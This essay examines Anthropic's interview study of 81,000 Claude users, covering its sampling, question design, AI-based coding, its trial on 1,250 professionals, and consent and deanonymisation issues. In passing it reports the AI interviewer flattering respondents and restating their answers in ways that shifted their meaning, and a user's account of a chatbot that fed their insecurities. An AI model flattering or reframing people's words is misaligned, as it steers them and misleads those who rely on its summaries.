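# What 81,000 Claude users told an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI

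## What the study was and why Anthropic ran it

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is an interview study of what Claude users hope for and fear from AI in general. Anthropic is the American company that develops Claude, an AI model that people use by typing to it in ordinary language. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people with accounts on Claude.ai, the service where the public uses Claude, to be interviewed. The interviewer was Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to hold a text interview from a set plan and to choose follow-up questions based on the answers.

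The study included 80,508 people, rounded to 81,000 in the title, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Anthropic Interviewer asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that go against their values. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories, and a small team led by the researcher Saffron Huang analysed them and published the results on 18 March 2026. Claude rated 67% of respondents as positive about AI overall. About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worry, raised by 27% of respondents, was that AI is unreliable.

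Anthropic said publicly that it ran the study because discussion of AI is mostly abstract projections of risk and benefit, and lacks a picture of what "AI going well" would mean to people who already use it. It also had a business reason, and told users in the notice sent with the invitation that it would use their answers to improve its models and services. The study is therefore both social research and customer research, and Anthropic, which sells the product, also chose the questions, the people to ask and the quotations to print.

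### What Anthropic could not learn from its own data

Anthropic already knew a good deal about how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that the company uses to study conversations in bulk. Claude notes attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. The tool then groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and summary that leave out private details. The tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. When Anthropic ran the tool on a million conversations, over 10% were about web and mobile app development and more than 7% were about teaching and learning.

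The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, used the same tool to study AI and work. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios that the team took around a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025).

The usage data covers only what happens in the chat. If someone asked Claude to draft a job application, the data would count a conversation about job applications, but it would not show whether the person sent the letter, got the job, or felt uneasy about not having written it. The privacy design limits the data further, since analysts see groups of conversations and cannot follow one person's story from beginning to end. When Anthropic introduced the interviewing tool on 4 December 2025, it said it did not know what people did with Claude's outputs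 afterwards, how they felt about them, or what part they imagined AI playing in their future (Anthropic, 2025). It concluded that it had to ask them directly.

An AI interviewer can ask thousands of people for their reasons without extra staff. Polls, the usual method, are cheap and easy to count, but a pollster has to write the possible answers in advance, and people seldom get to explain their choice. Human interviewers can ask for reasons, but Anthropic judged that even the 1,250 interviews in its trial of the tool on working professionals would have been expensive and slow for people to conduct. The answers given to an AI interviewer are still people's own accounts of their reasons, which may be incomplete or flattering to themselves.

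Anthropic presents the interviews as a continuation of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which members of the public helped write rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked approximately 1,000 Americans to vote on proposed rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from a growing consensus that the developers of language models should not alone decide how the models behave. Saffron Huang, the paper's first author, was then at the Collective Intelligence Project and later led the interview study.

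But the 2023 participants produced a list of rules, which a developer can train a model on, while the 2025 respondents described their lives and worries. Anthropic promised only that the 2025 answers would inform how it builds Claude.

### Some terms for reading the results

An *open question* lets respondents answer in their own words, while a *closed question* has them choose from a fixed set of answers. In the 2023 project, participants could vote for or against proposed rules, a closed task, and write new ones, an open task. Nearly everything in the 2025 interviews came from open questions, such as the one about the magic wand. Open questions can bring up answers that no researcher would have thought to list, but they also produce tens of thousands of pages of text that can't be tallied in raw form.

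Turning such text into numbers requires *qualitative coding*, reading each answer and giving it one or more labels from a list of defined categories. One respondent, a software engineer in Mexico, wrote that with AI's support they could leave work on time, collect their children from school and play with them. Anthropic prints this answer under "time freedom", but a different coder might have put it under "professional excellence" because the AI helped with work. The definitions are meant to settle such cases, and different definitions would give different percentages from the same interviews. The percentages also depend on how many labels each respondent can receive. Each respondent received one label for what they most wanted, so those shares add up to about 100%. They could receive any number of labels for their worries, so a respondent who raised three is counted three times.

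The percentages for worries also count only the people who mentioned each worry, not everyone who holds it. For example, 27% of respondents raised unreliability. The other 73% did not bring it up in a short conversation, but that does not mean they trust what AI tells them. A poll that asks people directly whether they have a worry will usually find a much higher share, so a gap between the two numbers would not by itself show that attitudes had changed.

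The percentages describe an *opt-in sample*, a group of people who chose to take part. Such samples are prone to *selection bias*, which occurs when the people in a sample differ from those outside it in ways that affect the answers. A gym owner who asks members whether they enjoy exercise, for example, will get a higher share of yeses than a survey of the whole town would. Anthropic's respondents all used Claude and were willing to spend time talking to it about AI. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Malte Kirchner, reporting on the study for the German technology site heise, made the same point in *AI Use*, but added that such people at least know from experience what they are talking about.

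The size of the sample does not make it representative of the public. For a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error on a percentage is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), which is about three percentage points for 1,000 people and a third of a point for 80,508. But the formula covers only the chance variation in random sampling, and Anthropic did not sample at random. A thousand people chosen to match the adult population, as Anthropic tried to do in 2023, can be a better guide to what the public thinks than 80,000 volunteers. The larger number does allow comparisons within the group, such as between lawyers and teachers or between users in Kenya and Japan, provided that the same kinds of people volunteered in each.

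### Is it the largest qualitative study ever?

Anthropic believes this is "the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted". Qualitative research examines what people say and mean in their own words rather than measurements. In a footnote, Anthropic listed the largest earlier projects it had found, the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", at about 60,000 participants each.

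USC Shoah Foundation's *Visual History Archive* began in 1994, when the film director Steven Spielberg set up a foundation to record the testimony of Holocaust survivors. It now holds 60,394 video testimonies from 69 countries in 45 languages, including some from survivors of other genocides. The foundation says it interviewed nearly 52,000 people between 1994 and 1999, and that it trained 2,300 candidate interviewers in 24 countries and hired 1,000 videographers for the work. A week before the recording, the interviewer met the witness to go through a questionnaire, which was 40 pages long, according to the Freie Universität Berlin, where researchers can use the archive. The interview usually took place in the witness's home, covered life before, during and after the Holocaust, and lasted two and a half hours on average.

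Anthropic told its users to expect 10 to 15 minutes of typing. If the interviews ran that long, the study contains roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours of conversation. The archive's recordings from the 1990s alone total about 130,000 hours, so the archive is at least six times the size of Anthropic's study in hours of conversation.

It is less clear that the archive is a study. Its founders wanted to preserve testimony for later generations and had no single research question. They did have the material coded, in a sense. USC Shoah Foundation's *Why Testimony?* explains that indexers watch each recording and label every one-minute segment with terms from a thesaurus of about 70,000. But the labels are meant to help historians find passages, not to report what share of survivors said a given thing. Many of the more recent testimonies also came from outside groups that often followed their own methods,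 as the foundation notes in *Collecting Testimonies*.

"Voices of the Poor" is closer to what Anthropic did. The World Bank wanted to hear from poor people for its *World Development Report 2000/2001*, and Petesch and Narayan, in *Voices of the Poor*, put the total at more than 60,000 men and women from sixty countries. That total includes people who took part in group discussions as well as individual conversations, so it is not a count of interviews. The best-known part of the project, fieldwork that followed a common guide in 23 countries, reached only about 20,000 people. Cornwall and Fujita (2012), in *Ventriloquising 'the Poor'?*, went back to the records of that fieldwork and counted 272 site reports, or roughly 75 people per site. Teams were meant to spend an average of four to five days at each site, but some stayed only two.

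So the claim holds up if the measure is the number of people who answered one set of questions under one design. On that measure, the archive's total falls to about 52,000 and that of the World Bank's fieldwork to about 20,000. "Most multilingual" also seems to hold against the archive, which has 45 languages. If the measure is the depth of each encounter, the claim fails by a wide margin. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reaches much the same view. It calls the claim plausible by headcount but notes that the depth and stakes of the earlier projects "were of a different order".

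Some researchers object to the word "qualitative" more than to the word "largest". In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), who teach interview methods at Penn State, accept that Anthropic collected qualitative data but deny that it carried out qualitative inquiry, by which they mean the effort to understand what people's experiences mean to them. They argue that a human interviewer notices tone and demeanour and can change course, while an AI interviewer acts only within the parameters its designers set. They also think the interviewer's background affects the interview. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. Good researchers reflect on such effects and disclose them, but Claude has no life history to share or reflect on.

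Part of this objection also applies to human interviewers. The World Bank's teams worked from fixed instructions too, and Cornwall and Fujita show how these could affect the results. Facilitators were instructed to let each group choose its own criteria for judging local institutions, then to check whether trust and four other criteria had come up and suggest any that were missing. One of the project's most publicised findings was that poor people trust their own institutions more than the state's. Cornwall and Fujita traced the quotations behind this finding to the original Latin American site reports and found that the reports gave a rather different picture.

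Their criticism is relevant to Anthropic for another reason. James Wolfensohn, then president of the World Bank, explained the project by saying "we needed to know about our clients as individuals", and Bank officials later quoted the poor to support policies the Bank already favoured. Anthropic was also questioning its own clients, and it asked about their hopes before their fears. Its researchers chose which quotations to publish.

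## December 2025: the interviewing tool and its trial on 1,250 professionals

Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer on 4 December 2025 and published the results of a trial on 1,250 working people at the same time. The trial was mainly a test of the tool before Anthropic used it on Claude users. All the questions were about AI at work, and the participants came from outside Claude.ai.

### Planning, interviewing and analysis

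The tool works in three stages. For the planning stage, Anthropic's researchers wrote a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an AI model receives before a conversation starts. It contained the goal of the research, the researchers' hypotheses about each group of participants, and advice on planning interviews that they had developed with the company's user research team. Claude turned this into specific questions and an order for the conversation. The researchers then reviewed the plan and edited it with Claude.

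A shared plan keeps hundreds of interviews on the same subject while leaving room for tangents, but it also lets the researchers' expectations shape the conversation. For example, Anthropic's stated goal for the interviews with scientists included learning about their "trust levels" and the barriers to using AI. If many scientists talked about trust, that was partly because Anthropic had decided to ask about it.

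Claude ran the interviews by itself, in text on Claude.ai, and each took about 10 to 15 minutes. Another system prompt contained instructions for interviewing well. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) reports that Claude opened its interviews with the scientists by asking them to talk through a recent research project from the initial idea to the final output. In several of these interviews, Li found, Claude's follow-up questions drew out details that the scientist had not given at first.

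In the analysis stage, a researcher worked with Claude on the finished transcripts. Claude received the transcripts and the interview plan, and answered the research questions with illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool grouped the themes and counted how many participants had raised each. Anthropic did not report checking these counts against counts by human readers.

People set the goal, approved the questions and wrote up the results, while Claude drafted the questions, asked them and did most of the reading. This makes the method fast, but a blind spot in the model can affect every stage. If Claude does not recognize that a remark is notable, it may not follow up on it in the interview or pick it out in the analysis.

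### Who took part and what they said

Anthropic found its participants on crowdwork platforms, websites where people do short tasks for pay, and required that each have another main occupation. It recruited 1,000 people without selecting for particular jobs. The largest groups of these worked in education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts, design and media (14%). It added 125 creative professionals, nearly half of them writers, and 125 scientists from more than fifty disciplines, because the role of AI in those fields is contested. All participants agreed to the public release of their transcripts.

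Anthropic warned that people recruited this way were mostly in Western countries and may be more positive about AI, or more experienced with it, than other workers. Crowdworkers might also let a chatbot answer for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the platform Prolific with their 712,930 submissions there. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Anthropic did not name the platforms it used, and Prolific is one of the better ones, but the result suggests that chatbot-written answers are unlikely to have distorted the trial much.

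In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 86% of the general sample said AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague announced that they hated AI, and told no one about their own work process. More than half (55%) expressed anxiety about what AI would mean for their future, while 41% felt secure and thought human skills irreplaceable. Only 8% of the sample were anxious and had no clear plan for responding. Almost half (48%) had considered moving towards a job managing AI systems.

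The creative professionals were more likely to report saving time (97%), and about as likely to mention managing their peers' judgement (70%). One photographer cut delivery times from 12 weeks to about three. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but several described moments when they were not in control. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

In 79% of interviews with scientists, trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI. A mathematician said that checking the output took as long as doing the work. Most scientists used AI for literature reviews, code and writing but not for hypotheses or experiments, although 91% wanted more help from it. These answers are about 2025 models, and Anthropic called the trial a snapshot that could not show how attitudes change.

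Anthropic also noted that the trial was not an experiment, so it could not show that AI had caused the gains people reported. People can also greatly overestimate such gains. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group how long some simple tasks would take with and without AI, and timed other people doing them. The first group expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds. These results do not refute the 86% of professionals who said AI saved them time, because each task took less than five minutes by hand and AI may save far more on longer work, such as a photographer's backlog.

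### Why self-reports and usage data disagreed

Participants described more collaborative use of AI than appears in records of how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts AI use into *augmentation*, where a person and the AI work on something together, and *automation*, where the AI does the task. In the trial, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the usage data, 47% was augmentation and 49% was automation, with the rest unclassified.

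The usage figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which defines augmentation and automation by the pattern of the conversation. Augmentation covers asking for an explanation, asking for feedback on one's own work, and working on a task with Claude over several rounds. Automation covers handing over a whole task, either with little discussion or with corrections along the way. Several rounds of joint work are hard to distinguish from a series of corrections, and a user might well label a conversation differently from the classifier.

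Anthropic offered five possible explanations for the gap:

- The people in the trial may differ from the people in the usage data.
- Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that a conversation looks more automated than the work really was.
- Participants may use other companies' AI for some tasks.
- What people say about how they use AI may differ from what they do.
- Professionals may experience their use as more collaborative than the conversations suggest.

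The difference between the groups is worth taking seriously. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about 36% of Claude conversations in August 2025, but only 16% of the trial's general sample worked in those fields. The usage data also included students doing coursework.

The two sets of figures could also differ because the interviews counted people and the usage data counted conversations, even if everyone described their habits correctly. Suppose two workers each have 10 conversations with Claude, 7 of them augmentation, while a third has 20, of which 5 are augmentation. Two of the three workers, or 67%, can truthfully say they mainly use AI for augmentation, but only 19 of the 40 conversations, or 48%, are augmentation. These invented numbers come close to the real ones because the heaviest user automates the most, and nobody knows whether the heaviest users in the trial did too.

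The split between automation and augmentation in the usage data also depends on which model classifies the conversations and when they took place. Claude did the classifying, and when Appel and colleagues ran an older Claude model on the same conversations, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the next report in the series, found that augmentation had regained the lead by November 2025.

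| What was measured | Unit | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial interviews, published December 2025 | People | 65% | 35% |
| Claude.ai, January 2025 | Conversations | 56% | 41% |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | Conversations | 47% | 49% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Conversations | 52% | 45% |

Anthropic compared the interviews with the August figures, the latest it had published at the time. Using the November figures instead shrinks the gap in augmentation from 18 percentage points to 13.

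Participants may have described their AI use accurately, but a study built on self-report can't replace a study of behaviour. A figure such as "65% augmentation" is therefore best read as how people see their own work. To find out how accurate such accounts are, researchers would need to compare each person's answers with records of that person's use. Anthropic later ran a survey that would allow this comparison. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of each user's own sessions, mainly to study how usage relates to people's expectations about their jobs.

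Sehgal and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the error in self-reports can be. They asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. The ChatGPT histories of the 408 workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, showed that 68% had done so. About 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users too. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all the workers surveyed should have said yes.

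Embarrassment does not seem to explain most of the difference. Sehgal and colleagues gave another group lists of statements and asked only how many were true, which hid each person's answer about AI. The estimate rose only to 14%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Many workers may have forgotten a single question to a chatbot, or not counted it as help. Respondents who describe their AI use to Claude could make the same mistakes.

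### What the satisfaction scores measure

After the interview, Anthropic asked participants to rate it from 1 to 7. For satisfaction, 97.6% gave it a 5 or higher, including 49.6% who gave it a 7. About 97% gave a 5 or higher for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, and 99% said they would recommend the format to others.

The scores show that people were willing to be interviewed this way and seldom disliked it, which matters for a company about to invite its users to do the same. But they are weak evidence that the answers were true. Someone who believes that they mostly collaborate with AI, but in fact hands over most tasks, would feel that an interview recording this belief had captured their thoughts perfectly. Participants also rated the conversation, not the analysis, so the scores don't measure whether Claude later categorized their answers correctly. The trial had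 no comparison group with human interviewers, who might have received equally high scores from paid participants.

More specific questions can bring out reservations that don't show up in a general rating. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering (2026)* reports that its 66 participants mostly rated their interviews well for comfort, clarity and pace, but were more divided about privacy, the absence of a human and how deeply the AI probed. One participant who was speaking aloud found that the system had recorded a cough as an answer.

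### What outside researchers found in the transcripts

Anthropic released the transcripts, so other researchers could use them to study different questions. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used all 1,250 to study what AI allows workers to hide from colleagues and clients. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to label each transcript for five things that AI can obscure: the writer's personal voice, ability to answer for the content, uncertainty, attention and effort.

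Workers often protected their voice and their ability to answer for the content. The researchers counted 344 cases of people guarding these and 464 of people letting AI obscure them. For uncertainty, attention and effort, they counted 50 cases of guarding and 822 of letting AI obscure them. One nursery teacher deleted the dashes that would have revealed that AI wrote her reports to parents. A software developer finished a job in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer and kept the rest of the day free. Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest that people guard what others can detect, and software cannot detect a lack of effort.

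This adds detail to the finding that 69% mentioned stigma, and it may help explain the gap between self-reported and actual AI use. Workers who want to be seen as doing their own work have a reason to describe AI as a collaborator. But many of them told Claude about work they had handed over completely, so they were not hiding everything.

Van Nuenen and colleagues also checked their model's labels against human judgement, which Anthropic had not reported doing. Two people coded 50 transcripts without seeing the model's answers, and matched it on 83% and 86% of judgements about whether a theme was present and how clearly. On Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was about 0.7 overall, which is good, but only about 0.25 for whether workers could answer for the content. The coders saw that theme more often than the model did.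 The trial's figures for stigma and anxiety also rest on AI labelling, and some of them could be off by as much without anyone knowing.

The release made it possible to identify some participants. Li found that 24 of the 125 scientists had mentioned published work and, with help from AI models, linked six of those interviews to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the person interviewed. Yet the script for the general workforce included an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

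Li told Anthropic the day after the release, and proposed taking the transcripts down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It kept the transcripts online and changed the accompanying description to clarify what participants had agreed to.

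## One week in December 2025: how users were invited and interviewed

Anthropic opened the interviews to Claude users on 4 December, the day it published the trial. A pop-up in Claude asked people to take part in research on "Your vision for the future of AI".

### Who could take part

Anthropic limited the study to people on its Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. They could answer the pop-up or follow a link in Anthropic's announcement. The interviewer was not available on Claude for Work, the version sold to businesses, or on the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software (Anthropic's terms for the December sessions). People who used Claude only through an employer's account therefore could not take part. Anthropic later said it had invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, which is slightly too broad.

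These rules added to the selection bias because new users could not take part, and people who had given up on Claude were unlikely to see a pop-up inside it. The link probably also brought in some people who follow Anthropic's research.

Anthropic did not publish how many people it invited, so nobody outside the company can calculate a response rate. According to a footnote in the newsletter essay *Compacting*, Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 of the interviews (29%) as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Discarding spam improves the results, but some people who gave very short answers may have had no strong feelings about AI, so the results may underrepresent indifferent users.

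### The questions

Claude did not keep the interviews in users' chat histories, but some participants saved copies and put them online. Four of these transcripts are *anthropic research subject #80,508*, by a software developer; *Interview with Claude* (2025), by a visual effects artist; *what the ai*, by a programmer who makes games; and one from the user austegard.com, in *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*. All four are in English and come from people who are comfortable with technical tools, so they are a poor guide to what respondents said. They are a good guide to the script, because passages that are the same in all four must have been fixed in advance. The interviewer asked, in this order:

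1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand and get AI's help with anything, what would it be?
3. What would that make possible for you?
4. Can you describe an experience with AI that felt like a step towards this vision?
5. Could companies develop or use AI in ways that go against your vision or your values?
6. Is there anything else that Anthropic should understand about chatbots in your life or in society?

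The third question's wording varied most because the interviewer adapted it to the wish the person had described. Between the fifth and sixth questions, the interviewer always asked in more depth about something the person had said earlier, while offering to stop there.

The wording of the fourth question matters for the finding that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted for 81% of respondents. Anthropic's report gives it as a yes-or-no question, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" In all four transcripts, the interviewer instead asked the person to tell it about such a time, which assumes there was one. This probably produced more examples than a neutral question would have. People could still answer that there wasn't one. Austegard.com, who had wished for a "co-brain" that remembers and connects ideas, replied that Claude helped with immediate questions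 but not in that way. The interviewer accepted this and moved on.

### One interview from start to finish

The developer who published *anthropic research subject #80,508* saw the pop-up in Claude's desktop app on 9 December. The interviewer introduced itself as an AI and asked the developer not to share health details or other private information.

In their first answer, the developer said they had last used a chatbot to write code and reword a social media post. For the magic wand question, they chose help with research, organising, planning and thinking, because small tasks kept them from the part of a project where they added the most value.

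The interviewer then asked two unscripted follow-up questions, which moved the conversation from help with chores to the developer's craft. It first picked up the developer's phrase "meat of an issue" and asked what they would do if AI took over the small tasks. The developer wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony" without having to play every instrument. The interviewer called this "a powerful image" and asked why the role mattered. The developer replied that they cared about how they made things as well as about the result, and wanted AI to be a collaborator rather than a replacement.

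As a step towards the vision, the developer named the planning mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and said it always left them feeling in control. The interviewer asked for a specific example. The developer had wanted to make an iPhone app work with CarPlay, Apple's system for car displays, but didn't understand all the technical details. They told Claude Code to research the problem without writing any code, and once they had a plan, building went quickly.

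The interviewer then asked the scripted question about what could go wrong. The developer disliked tools that produce impressive work from almost no input, and products that rewrite a user's instructions. Asked why this went against their vision, the developer answered, "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" When the interviewer returned to the subject later, the developer added that if a careful request gets a worse result than a lazy one, thinking hard beforehand is a waste of time.

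After thanking the developer and summing up the conversation, the interviewer asked whether there was anything else. The developer said the discussion had left out mental health. A couple of years earlier, when they were ill and stressed by work, they had started talking to a chatbot about it. At first this felt therapeutic. But the chatbot dwelt on their insecurities and encouraged them to keep exploring their feelings, and the developer spent a few days in "a pretty bad mental space". They came away thinking that talking to a language model is more like talking to yourself than to another person.

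None of the earlier questions had led the developer to mention the bad experience, which was in the past and unrelated to work. The question about what could go wrong was about the future of AI and the developer's own vision, which was about work. The interviewer then asked how AI systems could avoid such harm. The developer said that the main change had to be cultural, but wanted full protection for users under 18.

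### How the design affected the answers

In the other published transcripts, users also raised something new in response to the last question. The programmer in *what the ai* warned that flattering chatbots might lead some people into psychosis. The user in the Austegard.com transcript predicted enormous economic and political consequences, after answering the earlier question about fears by discussing chatbots with the wrong character for a co-brain. The visual effects artist asked whether Anthropic considered a single mother in data entry redundant.

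This suggests that people tended to answer the question about fears by naming threats to the wish they had just described. The question also mentioned values, so they could name unrelated fears too. In *Interview with Claude*, the artist had wished for an assistant to help manage life with ADHD, but named lost income and AI-made revenge porn as fears. Still, worries unrelated to a respondent's wish were less likely to come up, which is another reason the study's percentages for worries are probably too low.

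The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. By the time the question about fears came, respondents had been typing for several minutes, had described what they wanted, and had usually recalled a success. The essay *What do you want from AI?* reports that 97.6% gave a substantive answer about their vision and 88.1% about their concerns. Fatigue may explain part of that drop, but about 11% of respondents voiced no concern, so much of it may come from people who had nothing to report. Anthropic acknowledges that the order could have made people dwell on the positive and put less effort into the later answers. It used its results to test whether the order also explains why so many people mixed hope with fear.

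The interviewer's words may have influenced people too. It restated nearly every answer, and often praised it, before asking the next question. It praised at least seven of the 12 answers the developer gave after agreeing to start, with phrases such as "beautifully articulated" and "a profound insight". Survey researchers often prefer plainer follow-ups. In the experiment *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, one type of follow-up repeated a vague term from the answer and asked the person to say more. Praise is friendlier and may keep people typing, but it also shows them which kind of answer the interviewer praises.

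Some of the restatements changed what the person had said. After the developer described the bad few days with the chatbot, the interviewer called it "losing your sense of self", which the developer had not said. In *Interview with Claude*, the artist wanted reminders, an up-to-date calendar and automatic grocery orders. The interviewer suggested that the deeper goal was to free up mental bandwidth for "the work that actually matters to you". The artist said "Yeah", then talked about how hard life with ADHD was and barely mentioned work. People being interviewed rarely bother to correct a summary that is roughly right. A reader who relied on the "Yeah" could file this person under better work, though the artist's own words probably fit help with managing life better.

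The interviewer's thanks near the end also followed a template. In all four transcripts, the interviewer praised the person's honesty about "both" something good about AI and something worrying. This came too late to change the main answers, but it put a hope and a fear side by side in the interviewer's words.

The follow-up questions also corrected misunderstandings that a written form would have missed. The artist first described starting a forgotten computer render from a plane without mentioning AI. When the interviewer asked what part AI had played, the artist realised they had left out that Claude Code had found the right file and started the job. When austegard.com answered the question about fears with ideas for better AI memory, the interviewer rephrased the question and got a list of complaints about political censorship, flattery and commercialism.

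### What respondents agreed to

Anthropic told users before they chose to take part that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Under its terms for the December sessions, Anthropic could also use the answers to improve its models and services and store them for up to five years.

The interviewer was vaguer about this. Its opening message said only that the answers would help shape how Anthropic thinks about AI in everyday life. It mentioned building Claude only in its final message, after the person had answered everything, so someone who had not read the notice would have learned of that use too late to hold anything back.

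"Improve our models" can mean that staff use the findings to change Claude, or that they train a model on the transcripts. Anthropic did not specify which in the December terms, but it lists model training among the purposes in a later policy for its interview studies.

Anthropic removed user IDs, such as email addresses, before its product and research teams read the interviews. Its safety staff could also review any interview flagged for breaking its usage rules. In its general article on the tool, Anthropic describes the answers as "de-linked" from the user ID. This is more exact than "de-identified", the word it uses elsewhere, because what a person typed can still identify them. The developer, for example, had named their app, and a search for it might well lead to them. Li had found the same weakness in the trial's transcripts. Anthropic also checked the quotations it published in March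 by hand for identifying details.

Asking people to leave out private information gave only limited protection, partly because the interviewer sometimes asked for such information itself. It had told the visual effects artist not to share health details, but near the end of the interview it returned to the artist's remark about ADHD, called it "really vulnerable" and asked for more.

The interviewer could also use information that a respondent had not mentioned in the interview. If a user had turned on Memory, which lets Claude carry information between conversations, Anthropic allowed Claude to draw on it during the interview, but the answers were not saved to Memory. This may have happened in *Interview with Claude*, where the interviewer referred to the artist's work with n8n, a tool for automating tasks, though the artist never mentions n8n in the published transcript. The reference could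 also have been a guess, or the artist could have cut a line before publishing. If it came from Memory, some follow-up questions were based on conversations that people had with Claude for other reasons.

Anthropic changed the terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, five days after it published the results. Under the new terms, it may share answers with selected outside researchers and journalists, subject to the choices each person makes during the session. It may also combine answers with summaries of how people use Claude, and compare one person's answers across several studies. The December terms did not list sharing with outsiders, but they already allowed Anthropic to analyse answers alongside account information in anonymised form.

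## Winter 2025 to 2026: how the transcripts became percentages

Anthropic had far too many interviews for a small team to read, so Claude did most of the reading. Claude also seems to have helped remove the unusable interviews. *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the total from 112,846 to 80,508. Anthropic then built classifiers to sort the remaining interviews. Each classifier was Claude with written definitions of some categories and an instruction to label every transcript by them. Anthropic calculated the percentages by counting the labels.

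It isn't always clear which respondents a percentage describes. Anthropic says it filtered out people who did not answer the question about concerns, but does not specify in its main report whether it did so before arriving at the total of 80,508 respondents or only for some of the analysis. Only 88.1% gave a substantive answer to that question. If the percentages for concerns are based on just those people, the 26.7% who raised unreliability are 23.5% of all respondents.

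### What Claude recorded about each interview

Claude chose each respondent's one vision from nine categories, and found none in about 1% of transcripts.

Each person's answer about whether AI had taken a step towards their vision was also given one label. Six labels describe kinds of success, such as productivity or learning, and the seventh covers cases where AI had not delivered. The seven shares add up to exactly 100%, so the 81% who reported a step are everyone outside the seventh category. The published list has no category for vague answers, so any vague answers ended up under one of the seven.

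Respondents could have several concerns, so the shares for the thirteen main ones add up to 194%. Six less common ones, such as bias and environmental harm, bring the total to about 215%, or 2.15 concerns per person. That is close to the average of 2.3 that Anthropic reports.

The interviewer had no scripted question about work, so Claude inferred people's occupations from what they mentioned, as Anthropic explains in an April 2026 report on jobs based on the same interviews. The figures for lawyers or teachers therefore leave out any who never brought up their work. Inference can also go wrong, since people may describe what they do without saying whether it is their job. The programmer in *what the ai*, for example, builds software and makes games but never mentions whether either is a job. For the jobs report, Claude also looked for remarks in which people indicated that AI threatened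 their own job.

Claude rated the overall view of AI in each transcript from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted a 5 or higher as positive. By that rule, 67% of transcripts were positive. In the same report's chart of world regions, average negative sentiment is 33%. Since the two figures add up to 100%, Anthropic seems to have counted transcripts rated 4, the middle of the scale, as negative, which would include respondents who saw as much good as bad in AI. Claude may also rate the same opinion differently in different languages.

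For five pairs of benefits and harms, Claude recorded whether the respondent had seen the benefit or harm firsthand or only anticipated it. Firsthand includes things people watched happen to others, but not what they learned from the news. A teacher whose students can no longer write an essay without AI therefore counts as having seen cognitive atrophy (the loss of mental skills through reliance on AI) firsthand, as does someone who has noticed it in themselves.

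### How far the labels can be trusted

Anthropic describes its methods in an appendix, and its main report gives no rate of agreement between Claude and human readers. An earlier study gives some idea of how such classifiers work and how often people agree with them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) prints the prompts used to find emotional conversations in a sample of 4.5 million. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, received a whole conversation, then a question and a list of categories with their definitions. The software shuffled the list each time, presumably to keep the order from affecting the answer. Claude had to reply with only the names of the categories.

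To check Claude's labels, three people labelled 11 conversations, settled their disagreements, and then labelled 100 more independently. Their labels matched Claude's 84% of the time for the type of conversation, 90% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 94% for whether the user only wanted a piece of text written. Anthropic also tested its sentiment classifier on public collections of rated texts. It correctly classified 92% of film reviews, which were either positive or negative, but only 68% of tweets, which could also be neutral.

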